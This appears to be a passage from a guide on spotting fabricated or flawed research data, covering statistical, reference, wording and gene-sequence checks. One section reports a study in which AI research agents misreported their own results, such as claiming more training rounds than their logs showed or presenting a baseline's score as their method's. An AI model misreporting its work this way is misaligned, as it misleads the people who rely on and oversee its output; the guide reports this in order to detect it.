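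The same method works for means that are too close together. Dirk Smeesters, another psychologist, reported a quiz in which he expected six groups to score high and six to score low. The six high means ranged from 11.43 to 12.07. Their SD was 0.23, but with about 14 people per group, chance alone should have produced an SD of nearly 0.8. In 100,000 simulations of the high and low groups together, only 21 produced means as close to each other within each set. Smeesters told his university's committee that he might have miscoded two questions. Simonsohn points out that miscoding adds noise and would have pushed the means further apart. Both researchers resigned after their universities investigated.

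### First and last digits

The last digit of a precise measurement is mostly noise, so each digit from 0 to 9 should appear about a tenth of the time. People who make up numbers may avoid or favour some digits. The Embassy of Good Science's *Forensic Statistics to detect Data Fabrication* recommends a chi-square test for this. For each digit, the checker subtracts the expected count from the observed count, squares the result and divides it by the expected count, then adds the ten answers. With 200 measurements, the expected count for each digit is 20. If 0 and 5 each appear 8 times and every other digit appears 23 times, the sum is 18.0. Chance produces a sum above 16.9 only 5% of the time.

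The test works only when the last digit is noise. Nurses who read blood pressure from a dial often round to the nearest ten, so their genuine readings can fail the test. In another of Smeesters's studies, participants said how much they would pay for two T-shirts. People like round prices, so far more than a fifth of genuine answers are multiples of 5. Smeesters's data were suspicious because the share was only about a fifth, as if someone had picked the digits at random.

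In some data, first digits follow Benford's law, which gives the probability that a number starts with the digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d). This probability is 30.1% for 1 and falls to 4.6% for 9. The pattern arises, for instance, when a quantity grows by a constant percentage each year. It has to double to get from 100 to 200 but grow by only a ninth to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends much longer on numbers that start with 1 than on numbers that start with 9.

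*Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford's Law* (Eckhartt and Ruxton, 2023) lists the conditions for testing data against the law. The values should span several orders of magnitude, with many small ones and a few large ones, and nobody should have assigned or capped them. The tests work best with at least 200 values, but with several thousand, even trivial departures from the law become statistically significant. In the kidney trial, blood sodium would fail even if the data were real, because almost every reading is close to 140. Urine protein might qualify, because it can vary from a few milligrams a day to several thousand. Even when the first digits don't fit the law, later digits may, and under the law the digits 0 to 9 appear almost equally often in those later positions.

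Eckhartt and Ruxton tried three versions of the test on five datasets about animal behaviour, two of them from retracted papers. A test of the average digit flagged both retracted datasets and none of the others. The ordinary chi-square test also flagged one of the three comparison datasets, and a one-sided test flagged none of the five. The retracted data contained unexplained duplicates, which a direct search for repeats could also have found.

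Digit tests did worse on data that people fabricated on request. In *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019), researchers invented 28 datasets for the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of printed words. Digit tests were no better than chance at telling these from 21 genuine datasets. A single paper also seldom contains enough suitable numbers for these tests.

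### Repeated rows and copied noise

Copying data is easier than inventing it, and the evidence it leaves is simpler to interpret. Every real measurement contains random error, and the same pattern of error should not occur twice. Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, published two papers with colleagues about transistors made from slightly different materials. Physics Today's *Bell Labs convenes committee to investigate questions of scientific misconduct* reports that when other researchers laid a curve from one paper over a curve from the other, the noise matched "down to each supposedly random wiggle". Spotting this took no knowledge of transistors. A committee examined 24 allegations and found misconduct by Schön in 16, according to Physics Today's *Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct*. The committee called six of the other eight troubling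 but did not find the evidence in them compelling.

GIJN's *Telltale Data Signs of Bogus Scientific Papers and Fraudulent Academic Research* describes how cancer researcher Steven Zielske noticed two identical graphs for different cell lines in a 2018 paper. He compared this to pouring water into two glasses with his eyes closed and filling both to exactly the same level. The journal later retracted the paper.

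Repeats can also appear in a table of averages. *The value of statistical tools to detect data fabrication* (Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen, 2016) reproduces a table from a retracted paper by Ruys and Stapel in which 15 of the 32 cells are duplicates. A few matches would not be evidence of fabrication. If 32 numbers were drawn at random from 200 equally likely values, we would expect two or three matching pairs, and coarser rounding would produce more. Repeats can also be legitimate. Two comparisons may share one control group, and an instrument that reaches its upper limit gives the same reading for many patients.

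### Effects too large for the measurement

An invented effect can be too big to be plausible. Researchers often express the difference between two groups in standard deviations (SDs), which lets readers compare effects across fields. In the hot sauce experiment, participants on the stage and those in the orchestra pit differed by about 1.8 SDs, roughly the difference in height between men and women. Even someone with no training in psychology can doubt that a flight of stairs changes kindness that much.

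Measurement error also limits how strongly two variables should correlate. The reliability of a questionnaire is the correlation expected between two sets of scores if the same people answered it twice under the same conditions. If two questionnaires have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between them should not exceed √(0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.65, apart from sampling error. A reported correlation of 0.9 in a large sample would need an explanation.

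Where no such limit exists, the checker has to compare the effect with those in similar studies. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) also describes the maximal positive control, an experiment that researchers design to produce the largest plausible effect. If a paper reports a larger effect than this experiment produces, something is probably wrong.

*Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025) compared retracted psychology articles with legitimate ones. Effect sizes were noticeably larger in the retracted articles, while GRIM and GRIMMER separated the two groups no better than chance. Effect size may be less useful for detecting fraud that hasn't yet been caught, since an enormous effect is one reason people start investigating. It is also a dangerous signal for a model to rely on, because a genuine breakthrough has a large effect too.

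The opposite anomaly is a relationship that should exist but doesn't. Fabricators who fill in one column at a time tend to forget that the columns are related. In Smeesters's data, the prices people offered for two nearly identical T-shirts correlated at −.67. When Simonsohn ran the study himself, the correlation was .80. The blog Data Colada describes a dataset in which ratings of shame and embarrassment correlated at −.27. In the Stroop study, tests of correlations, variances and effect sizes ranged from fairly good to excellent at detecting invented data. Most papers don't print enough correlations for this check, so it usually requires the raw data.

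### What the patient records reveal

Carlisle's 2020 study measured how much difference the raw data make. As an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, he examined all 526 randomised trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them he also obtained the individual patient data, a spreadsheet with one row per patient. He looked for copied figures and rows, impossible values and wrong calculations, whether or not the authors knew about them. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its problems would have led to a retraction after publication.

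| | With patient records | Without patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 153 | 373 |
| Judged to contain false data | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Judged fatally flawed ("zombie") | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

Part of this gap comes from how Carlisle chose the trials. Until early 2019, he requested records only when he was already suspicious. After that, the journal requested them routinely, but only from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts. The early requests matter little, because they covered only 16 trials and he still judged that 59 of the later 137 contained false data. The choice of countries does not fully explain the gap either. Among trials from mainland China, he judged that nearly half of the 56 with records contained false data, but only one of the 40 without. A harder problem is that Carlisle made these judgements alone, knowing who the authors were. He acknowledges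 this and wonders whether his expectations about some countries influenced him.

With a threshold of 0.01 for the combined p-value, his own baseline test would have caught only 12 of the 73 trials with false data, and it would also have flagged 13 of the other 453. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 6, which is probably too high, because low p-values had prompted most of the early requests for records.

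The spreadsheets typically had about 4,500 cells to check, compared with ten or so means and SDs in a baseline table. Carlisle coloured cells by value to make repeats visible, plotted columns in their original order and sorted the rows in different ways. In one trial with 536 patients, he found copied blocks only after sorting the rows by age, height and weight. By then, he had edited the paper through five revisions and the journal had published it. In another trial, he missed repeated sequences until the fourth revision. The authors then said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

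A reader who sees only the text will therefore struggle to detect false data. If the 373 trials without records had contained false data as often as the others, Carlisle would have found about 163 cases, but he found 6. The true number was probably lower than 163, since he had asked for records where he expected trouble, but a clean-looking paper still provides little reassurance. If a model finds nothing wrong in the kidney trial, it should report to the pharmacist that the text passed its checks and that nobody has examined the patient records.

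### Patterns found after looking

Some odd patterns are visible in a paper's text. Carlisle rejected one trial without seeing its records partly because all 32 of its reported rates had even numerators, such as 26 out of 100 and 66 out of 100. If each numerator were equally likely to be odd or even, the chance of all 32 being even would be one in 2³², or about one in four billion. But the rates may not be independent, which would make the chance higher. If 26 patients in a group of 100 are dissatisfied, the other 74 are satisfied, so an even count for one rate guarantees an even count for the other. If the 32 rates formed 16 such pairs, the chance would be about one in 65,000.

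No one had planned to test for even numerators, and Carlisle would presumably have been just as struck if they had all been odd, or all multiples of three. There are so many possible patterns in a paper that an observant reader will usually find a rare one. If a model runs 20 independent tests on a genuine paper, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will flag something 18% of the time. With 100 tests, it will do so 63% of the time. A reader who scans for anything unusual is in effect running an unknown number of tests, so no calculation can correct for them afterwards.

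The remedy is to treat the first observation as a hypothesis and test it on different data. Simonsohn had tested the hot sauce paper only because its SDs looked odd, so he applied the same measure to other papers by Sanna and to a recent issue of a psychology journal. The SDs differed by no more than a quarter of their standard error in all 17 sets of results from Sanna's papers, but in only 4 of the 39 sets by other authors. He then obtained the raw data, ruled out reporting errors and repeated the simulations without assuming a normal distribution.

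Eckhartt and Ruxton recommend a similar routine for digit tests. The investigator should first explain why the data ought to follow Benford's law, then test them alongside comparable datasets that nobody suspects. Ideally, the person running the test should not know which dataset is under suspicion. A model that has only one paper can at least use a fixed list of tests, report how many it ran and divide the significance threshold by that number. For 20 tests at an overall level of 1%, each result would need a probability below 0.05%. If the model notices a pattern in one table, it can test for that pattern in the paper's other tables.

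Checking a second dataset can also leave the question open. Simonsohn found a couple of papers that looked fabricated, but the authors' other work did not show the same pattern. The pattern may have been a coincidence, or a research assistant may have tampered with the data. He advises contacting authors privately, giving them plenty of time to respond, and reporting any remaining suspicion only to the bodies responsible for investigating it.

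## Checking the references and where the numbers came from

Anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists, so the reference list is one of the easiest parts of an unfamiliar paper to check. An invented reference doesn't prove that the data are invented too, but it leaves the claim that cites it without evidence. A full check covers six questions:

| Question | What a failure can mean | What the checker needs |
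|---|---|---|
| Does the cited work exist? | An invented reference, or a real work missing from the databases | Search tool |
| Do the authors, year, journal and identifier match? | A reference written by a chatbot, or a copying mistake | Search tool |
| Is the work relevant? | Padding, or a favour to another author | Often just the title |
| Does it support the claim? | Misreading or exaggeration | The cited paper's full text |
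| Has a journal retracted it? | A claim based on discredited evidence | Up-to-date search |
| Do the citations cluster around one group? | A citation ring, or a very small field | The list, and similar papers to compare |

### How to check a reference

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, automated the search for missing works. They took 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences and looked up references to those conferences or to arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. For each cited title, their program found the closest title in several databases and calculated

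similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits) / (length of the longer title)

A 60-character title with four wrong letters scores 0.93. If no title in the databases reached 0.9, they searched for the work by hand.

Most of the unmatched references were real. The program found 2,950 papers with at least one unmatched reference, but the manual search confirmed an invented reference in only 295. Many of the other unmatched references came from errors in reading the PDF. Only 5% of papers with a single unmatched reference contained an invented one, compared with 61% of papers with four and all ten papers with nine or more. A model that fails to find one title should therefore report that it found no match and keep looking.

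Search engines can also list papers that don't exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that exist only as citations in other papers. The checker needs to find the paper itself or its page on the publisher's site.

If the work exists, the checker compares its details with the reference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, describes a reference with a real title and the correct conference but entirely wrong authors. The listed authors were all prominent in the field, so a specialist might have found the reference more convincing than an outsider would.

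Small mismatches are weak evidence that a reference was invented. About one in four references in medical journals contains an error, according to reviews cited in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, ran 100 references from two AI search tools through an online checker. It flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real works with faulty records, such as a missing identifier or an altered title. Sakai and colleagues counted a reference as invented only if they found no such work, or found a similar one but could not confirm at least two key details.

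A model can often judge relevance from the title. For example, an article on kidney stones in dogs is the wrong source for the kidney paper to cite for the usual death rate in patients. Checking whether a relevant paper supports the claim is harder, because the checker has to find the passage. The kidney paper might say that 30% of untreated patients die within a year when the cited article reports 30% over five years. Zhao and colleagues consider such misuse of real papers more common than invented titles and harder to detect. Tay mentions SemanticCite, a tool that reads the full text and labels each citation as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain.

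The checker needs to look up a paper's retraction status afresh, because it can change after a model's training ends. flyingpenguin's blog post *Integrity Breach* follows a study promoting ChatGPT in education that had 504 citations when the journal retracted it in April 2026, almost a year after publication. Authors who cited it before then could not have known about the retraction, so the checker should compare the citation and retraction dates. Retraction Watch, a website that reports on retractions, has a searchable database of more than 65,000. A paper's absence from it is only mildly reassuring, since GIJN reports that of 712 problematic genetics papers researchers identified in 2022, 97% remained uncorrected.

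In a citation ring, authors or journals cite each other to raise their citation counts. The checker can count how many references go to each research group and compare this with other papers on the topic. Concentration alone proves little, because three groups may have published nearly everything on a rare kidney disease. It is more suspicious if the favoured papers are also irrelevant. Some clusters are visible only when several papers are compared. CIDRAP describes 11 papers with the same two core authors, published in one surgical journal in 2025, that together contained 15 invented references on subjects as different as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria.

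### How common invented references are

The largest count of individually verified cases in biomedicine comes from an audit that Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University published in The Lancet in May 2026. They examined about 2.5 million open-access papers that appeared between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. Of the roughly 126 million references in these papers, 97.1 million had a PubMed identifier, which should lead to one particular paper. CIDRAP describes the main steps:

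1. Retrieve the record for the identifier and compare it with the reference.
2. If they differ, filter out likely false alarms, then search for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.
3. If the title exists, count the wrong identifier as an ordinary error. If none of the four has it, count the reference as fabricated.

Researchers flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated and estimated that 91% of such flags were correct. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), there were about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023. The rate rose sharply from mid-2024 and reached about 57 per 10,000 in early 2026, when one paper in 277 contained at least one fabricated reference.

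The timing fits the spread of chatbots, since papers written with their help in 2023 would have started to appear in large numbers around mid-2024, but the audit could not determine the cause. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists paper mills, deliberate misconduct and uncritical use of AI as possible explanations. CIDRAP adds that changes in which journals the database includes may have contributed.

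The true rate of invented references is probably much higher than the Lancet audit found. Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references from four collections of papers, including a sample of the same biomedical archive. They measured how many references had no match before language models came into wide use, then treated any later excess as invented. By August 2025, the excess in the biomedical archive was 0.27% of references. The Lancet audit's rate for late 2025 was about a twentieth of that, or 0.013%, at about 39 checked references per paper. The audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, which invented references may well lack. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could also be too high, because anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would add to the excess.

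In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often models invent references. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked models to supply it in full, without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes, and only 14.9% were correct in every detail. The five models released in 2026 did better, with 35.3% invented and 31.8% fully correct. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Ministral 3B, a small model, had the highest, 98.4%.

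The details were often wrong even when the paper was real. Among references with a real title and a working identifier, the journal was correct 97.1% of the time but the author list only 51.7%. Typically, the first author was right and the model had invented the others. The tool that Tay used compares only the first author and could miss this error, so a checker should compare the whole list.

Most of the passages had originally contained an invented reference, but the models rarely reproduced it, so a list of known fakes would catch few new ones. The results also suggest that a model shouldn't vouch for a reference from memory. Search tools help a lot. None of the 100 references in Tay's test was invented. Tay says these tools first retrieve real records, then use ordinary code to check each citation against them.

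### What an invented reference says about the data

Topaz told the journalist 林 (2026), in an interview in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that reference errors before chatbots were mostly mistakes about real papers, such as a wrong page number or a misreported finding. He began the audit after a chatbot added an invented reference to a commentary he was writing. He missed it when he checked the references, but the journal's editor noticed it.

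*谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a clearer case, a commentary on the ageing brain that the journal PNAS retracted in July 2026. The commentary's authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references and did not check the output. Most of the dozen or so published references could not be found in public databases. The authors had presumably chosen real papers, and a commentary has no experimental data to invent.

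The large surveys also point to carelessness. In the Lancet audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had only one or two invented references. Zhao and colleagues found invented references spread thinly across many papers, and more often in papers whose abstracts read as if a language model had helped write them. Sakai and colleagues note that authors may also copy a fake reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a chatbot themselves, and argue against penalising authors automatically.

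arXiv takes a stricter view and bans authors for a year if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, argued that such evidence "means we can't trust anything in the paper", as Research Information reports. This is a reasonable rule for authors, who are responsible for what they submit. As an inference about the data, it goes too far. An author can measure 202 patients carefully and still let a chatbot write the introduction.

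The likelihood ratio for invented data is hard to estimate because it depends on how often papers with invented data also contain invented references. The nearest figure comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that the rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts arXiv rejected as in those it accepted. arXiv rejects papers for many reasons, so this ratio mainly reflects general quality. If the same ratio held for invented data, prior odds of 1 to 16 would rise to about 1 to 4, which would justify a closer look but not an accusation.

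The number of invented references and their place in the argument also matter. An invented reference in the kidney paper's opening paragraph barely affects the result. But if the authors decided how many patients to enrol using an expected death rate from a paper that doesn't exist, the trial's design is in doubt. The Lancet audit found a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references checked were invented. When so many are invented, the author may not have read the literature at all, and the pharmacist should not rely on anything in the paper without checking it independently.

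### Real numbers attached to the wrong thing

A number can also be real but mislabeled. Suppose that 12 of the 104 patients on the kidney drug (11.5%) had died after 30 days, but the paper reports this as the death rate after a year. The figure would pass the percentage check and the tests for suspicious digits or missing noise, because it comes from real patients. Only a contradiction elsewhere in the paper, such as a graph showing more deaths by six months, would reveal the mistake.

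In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in papers by AI research agents, language models that run experiments and write up the results. In the benchmark they used, nine agents each wrote papers on fifteen scientific problems and submitted all their files. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed an integrity check by another model. Most failures were mismatches between what the agent wrote and what it had done. In one paper, the agent claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320.

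Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 211 reported results from 17 papers back to the agents' files. They found the right source for 158. Another 47 appeared in the files only as a different quantity, and 6 did not appear at all. Some agents had reported a standard deviation as a mean, or one run's result as the average of several. In one case, the 0.9992 score reported for the agent's new method belonged to the older method it was supposed to beat. After adjusting for how they had sampled the numbers, the researchers estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong source.

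That share may be too high. When they altered the last digits of reported numbers, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the agent's files. An invented number could also match by coincidence and be counted as misattributed. This may have happened with a reported ratio of 1.57, which matched only a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. They describe only a few of the matches as unrelated in this way, so most of the 47 are probably real mix-ups.

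Because almost any number appears somewhere in such files, searching for the value is not enough. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks the context:

1. Find every entry in the result files that rounds to the printed number.
2. Compare the words around the entry with the words around the number in the paper. The score is the number of shared words divided by √(distinct words in both) × √(words in the paper's context).
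3. Repeat this with up to ten slightly altered numbers, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 for 0.4583.
4. Confirm the number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every altered number.

For example, if the paper's context has eight words, the file entry has four, and they share three, there are nine distinct words and the score is 3/(√9 × √8), or 0.35.

The program confirmed 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those were correctly sourced. However, 80 of the 126 it did not confirm were also correctly sourced, so a lack of confirmation does not mean a number is false. Claude Opus 5.5, given the best-matching entries for each number, accepted 95% of the correctly sourced ones but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. When the two methods were compared on 129 of the numbers, they both accepted the same 52, of which 51 were right. It therefore makes sense to accept the numbers that pass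 both checks and have a person check the rest.

These rates come from one benchmark in the computational and physical sciences, and two of the researchers did the labelling themselves. Human authors may mix up numbers more or less often. The method also requires the result files, which most published papers don't include.

### Records to request

If the references have no problems and the numbers are consistent, checking further requires records from outside the paper. For the kidney trial, the most useful record is the spreadsheet with one row per patient. The Transmitter's *The retraction files* reports that the largest trial of the drug leucovorin for autism was retracted after a reanalysis of its data found errors and failed to reproduce the results.

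The checker should also ask where the data came from. According to The Transmitter's *Retraction*, Springer Nature retracted or removed nearly 40 publications whose neural networks were trained on pictures of children's faces from autism websites. The publisher was concerned about consent and the reliability of the data, and correct calculations would not have resolved either problem.

Running the analysis code on the patient records should reproduce every number in the printed tables, and any number the code doesn't produce needs an explanation. This check would reveal a 30-day death rate labelled as a one-year rate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert numbers into a paper directly from the result files instead of retyping them, which would also make the check easier.

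A trial's registration is often the easiest record to obtain because public registries are searchable. The entry should date from before the first patient enrolled and state the planned number of patients and the main outcome. If the registry lists kidney function as the main outcome and the paper emphasises deaths, the authors may have changed the outcome after seeing the results. This also happens in genuine trials, so the mismatch casts doubt on the paper's conclusion more than on whether the patients existed.

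To verify ethics approval, the checker needs the committee's name, the approval number and the date, and can then ask the committee to confirm them. Even when genuine, registration and ethics approval show only that someone planned a trial, not that it took place as described or that its results are real.

A model with a search tool can look up the registry entry and draft a message for the pharmacist to send to the authors requesting the other records. The message should name the figures in question, because a general demand for "the data" is easy to ignore. A refusal doesn't prove fabrication, since patients may not have consented to sharing or a company may own the records. The authors may still be able to let an independent statistician inspect the records under a confidentiality agreement.

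## Checking the text for contradictions and meaningless wording

A paper can contradict itself in its sentences as well as in its numbers. For example, if the kidney trial reports how tired the patients felt but its methods section mentions only blood tests, the two don't fit, because a blood test can't show how tired someone feels. A reader can notice this without knowing anything about kidneys or asking for the trial's records.

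### Contradictions in methods, dates and terms

This invented passage contains five contradictions, each marked with a letter:

> We enrolled 202 patients between March 2022 and February 2023 and followed each for 24 months, ending in June 2024 (a). Patients took one 50 mg tablet twice a day, a daily dose of 100 g (b). We defined response as survival for one year. We recorded deaths, took blood samples and collected no other data. On the drug, the mean response was 14 ml per minute (c) and patients felt less tired (d). Among patients over 70, 9 of 31 died on the drug and 8 of 30 on placebo. The drug therefore reduced deaths at every age (e).

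| Mark | Contradiction | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| a | A patient who joined in February 2023 could not complete 24 months before February 2025 | The authors followed patients for up to 24 months |
| b | Two 50 mg tablets make 100 mg, not 100 g | A typing mistake |
| c | Response first means survival, then something measured in millilitres per minute | The authors also used the word for a change in kidney function |
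| d | Deaths and blood samples don't show how tired people feel | The authors forgot to mention a questionnaire |
| e | In patients over 70, 29% died on the drug and 27% on placebo | The authors meant deaths overall |

A model can search for each kind of problem separately. It can put the dates in order, add up the stated durations, and convert all doses to the same unit. It can also replace a defined term with its definition wherever the term appears again. "The mean survival for one year was 14 ml per minute" is obviously wrong, while the original sentence, with the defined term in it, sounds normal. The model can also look for the step in the methods that produced each result and the figures that support each conclusion.

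Careless editing could explain all five. A result without a method is probably more suspicious than a wrong unit, but nobody seems to have reliably counted how often genuine papers contain either, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio. The wrong unit may matter most to the pharmacist, because copying it into the dosing note would multiply the dose by a thousand.

Some real papers contain starker contradictions. In a gene knockdown experiment, researchers add a short piece of RNA that silences one gene. They compare the treated cells with cells given a control RNA, which should silence nothing. *Semi-automated fact-checking of nucleotide sequence reagents in biomedical research publications* (Labbé, Grima and colleagues, 2019) mentions experiments in which the same RNA served as both treatment and control, yet gave different results. Unless the researchers pasted the wrong sequence into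 the paper, this is impossible, and anyone can spot it by comparing two strings of letters.

### Tortured phrases

Odd wording can also reveal a problem. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) describes papers in which strange synonyms replace established technical terms. "Artificial intelligence" becomes "counterfeit consciousness", and "signal to noise" becomes "flag to clamor". *Year after year*, a 2024 study of conference papers, gives the example of "glucose bigotry" for "glucose intolerance". The usual cause is paraphrasing software, which some authors use to hide copied text from plagiarism checkers. It swaps words one at a time, even in fixed terms such as "glucose intolerance".

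Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov found the first phrases by chance while reading recent papers. A paper with one such phrase often contains others, so they searched for those too. In May 2021 they entered 30 phrases into Dimensions, an academic search engine, and the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matches.

The journal's dates were also odd. The median time from submission to acceptance was 161 days in its 2018–2020 volumes but 25 days in early 2021. Thirty papers shared the same submission, revision and acceptance dates, to within a day. Cabanac and colleagues could not explain this by any normal editorial process. The dates cast doubt on the journal's peer review, though not on any particular paper's data.

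Their website, the Problematic Paper Screener, automates the search:

1. It keeps a list of known tortured phrases, called fingerprints, with the term a reader would expect in each case.
2. It searches for them in Dimensions, which covers about 130 million articles.
3. It lists papers that contain at least five of the phrases, or one obvious phrase such as "sign to clamor".
4. Volunteers read the listed papers, report problems on PubPeer and suggest new phrases.

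In October 2021, the list had 276 phrases and matched 1,694 papers (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022, *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment*). By early 2025, it had 6,545 phrases and had flagged 18,582 papers (Clausse, Badalova and colleagues, 2025, *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences*). Journals had retracted only about 2,900 of those papers. The list has since grown to more than 7,000 phrases.

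A single match is weak evidence. In June 2026, the Problematic Paper Screener's *'Tortured Phrases' Detector* page listed only 3% of the papers with at least one match. Some phrases have legitimate uses, such as "enormous information", and the Dimensions database ignores punctuation, so a match can run across two sentences. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues compared the Screener with a new program that searches articles directly. Of the first 200 results they checked, 48 were false alarms, caused by problems with the database and the queries.

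The list also misses phrases that nobody has noticed yet. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found tortured phrases in 2 of 101 sampled papers. Using the Screener, it found only nine more among the 7,375 papers in its initial search. With only two cases in the sample, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

Spotting a new tortured phrase usually takes some knowledge of the field. Nick Wise, an engineer at Cambridge, started by putting "heat transfer" into an online paraphrasing tool, which returned "warmth move". He told Singh Chawla (2023) that he found such papers more easily in his own field because he knew the correct terms. A model can recognise the terms of most established fields. In other fields, it can compare the text with the titles in the reference list. Cabanac and colleagues thought it strange that authors would cite papers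 that use the standard term and then write a tortured version themselves.

Abbreviations allow a similar check, because paraphrasing software may change a name but leave its initials unchanged. Even a reader who has never heard of the World Trade Organization can see that "World Exchange Association (WTO)" is wrong. But the check raises many false alarms. Clausse and colleagues ran it on a large social science archive and examined 5,048 of the mismatches by hand, but found only five more problematic documents. Many mismatches were translations, such as an English name followed by the initials of the French one.

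Tortured phrases are more direct evidence of disguised copying than of invented data, so the results may be real but belong to someone else. Clausse and colleagues treat the phrases as evidence of paper mills, while Cabanac, in *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022), more cautiously calls them "tips" that direct attention to suspect papers. The pharmacist shouldn't rely on such a paper, whether its results were copied or invented, because nobody can tell which patients its numbers describe.

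### SCIgen and text without meaning

A reader can usually translate a tortured phrase back into the normal term, but the computer science papers produced by SCIgen, a program that three MIT students wrote in 2005, have no original meaning to recover. The students wanted to expose conferences with low standards, and MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals* reports that one conference accepted their paper without review.

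SCIgen uses a context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing placeholders with words or further placeholders. A tiny version could have three rules:

- SENTENCE becomes "We use THING to improve THING."
- THING becomes "distributed hash tables", "Byzantine fault tolerance" or "the QUALITY evaluation of THING".
- QUALITY becomes "scalable" or "random".

The program chooses at random, so it might write "We use the scalable evaluation of distributed hash tables to improve Byzantine fault tolerance." The terms are real and the grammar is correct. But "context-free" means that the program fills each placeholder without regard to the surrounding text, so no sentence builds on the one before.

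*Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated Text* (2010) describes SCIgen papers as practically indistinguishable from human writing until someone with the right background tries to understand them. A program can detect these papers without understanding them, because SCIgen has a small vocabulary and uses it in similar proportions every time. One method compares word counts. For two texts of equal length, the simplest version adds up the differences in how often each word appears, then divides by the total number of words in both. This distance is 0 if the counts are identical and 1 if the texts share no words. If the differences between two 1,000-word papers add up to 900, the distance is 900/2,000, or 0.45. A paper unusually close to known SCIgen papers was probably generated by SCIgen too.

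The Problematic Paper Screener instead searches for stock phrases from the grammar, such as "though many skeptics said it couldn't be done". Cabanac and Labbé used this kind of search in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* and found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers. About 84% of the detector's flags were correct. Publishers had retracted 12 of the papers and silently removed 34, but the other 197 were still available. Some contained genuine references, which the fraudsters had added to raise citation counts, so checking whether the references exist would not have exposed them.

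Both methods work only for a known generator, and *Measuring Global Similarity between Texts* (2014) already expected fake-paper generators to improve. For other text, a model can check whether the paper defines a suspicious term, reports a measurement of it or relies on it later. If the paper does none of these for "the osmotic entropy of the dose gradient", the invented phrase from the kidney paper, the model should tell the pharmacist that the paper never explains the phrase. It shouldn't declare the phrase meaningless, because authors in a small field may leave out definitions that their usual readers know.

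### Templates and wrong gene sequences

Paper mills can also save work by reusing a plausible template and changing only the details. In 2017, Jennifer Byrne, a cancer researcher in Sydney, and Labbé noticed a group of strikingly similar papers, each describing the effects of silencing a single gene in cancer cells (Byrne, Park and colleagues, 2022, *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations*). Because there are many genes and many cancers to combine, a template like this can produce a long series of papers whose titles make them look different.

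Similarity alone proves little, since genuine laboratories also repeat standard experiments and describe them in standard language. But 38 of the 48 papers in the group also contained at least one wrongly identified gene sequence. These sequences are strings of letters that specify a piece of DNA or RNA. No one can tell by eye which gene a string belongs to, but anyone can look it up in a public database with a search program called blastn.

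Labbé and colleagues built a tool, Seek & Blastn, that does most of this automatically:

1. Extract each sequence from the paper, along with the text's claim about whether it targets a gene.
2. Run blastn to find out which human gene, if any, the sequence matches.
3. Flag the sequence if the match contradicts the claim.

On the original 48 papers, 38 of the tool's 39 flags were correct. On 155 other papers, only 31 of 79 flags were correct, so a person has to verify each one. For 30% of the sequences in the second group, the tool also either did not read the sequence correctly or missed what the text claimed about it.

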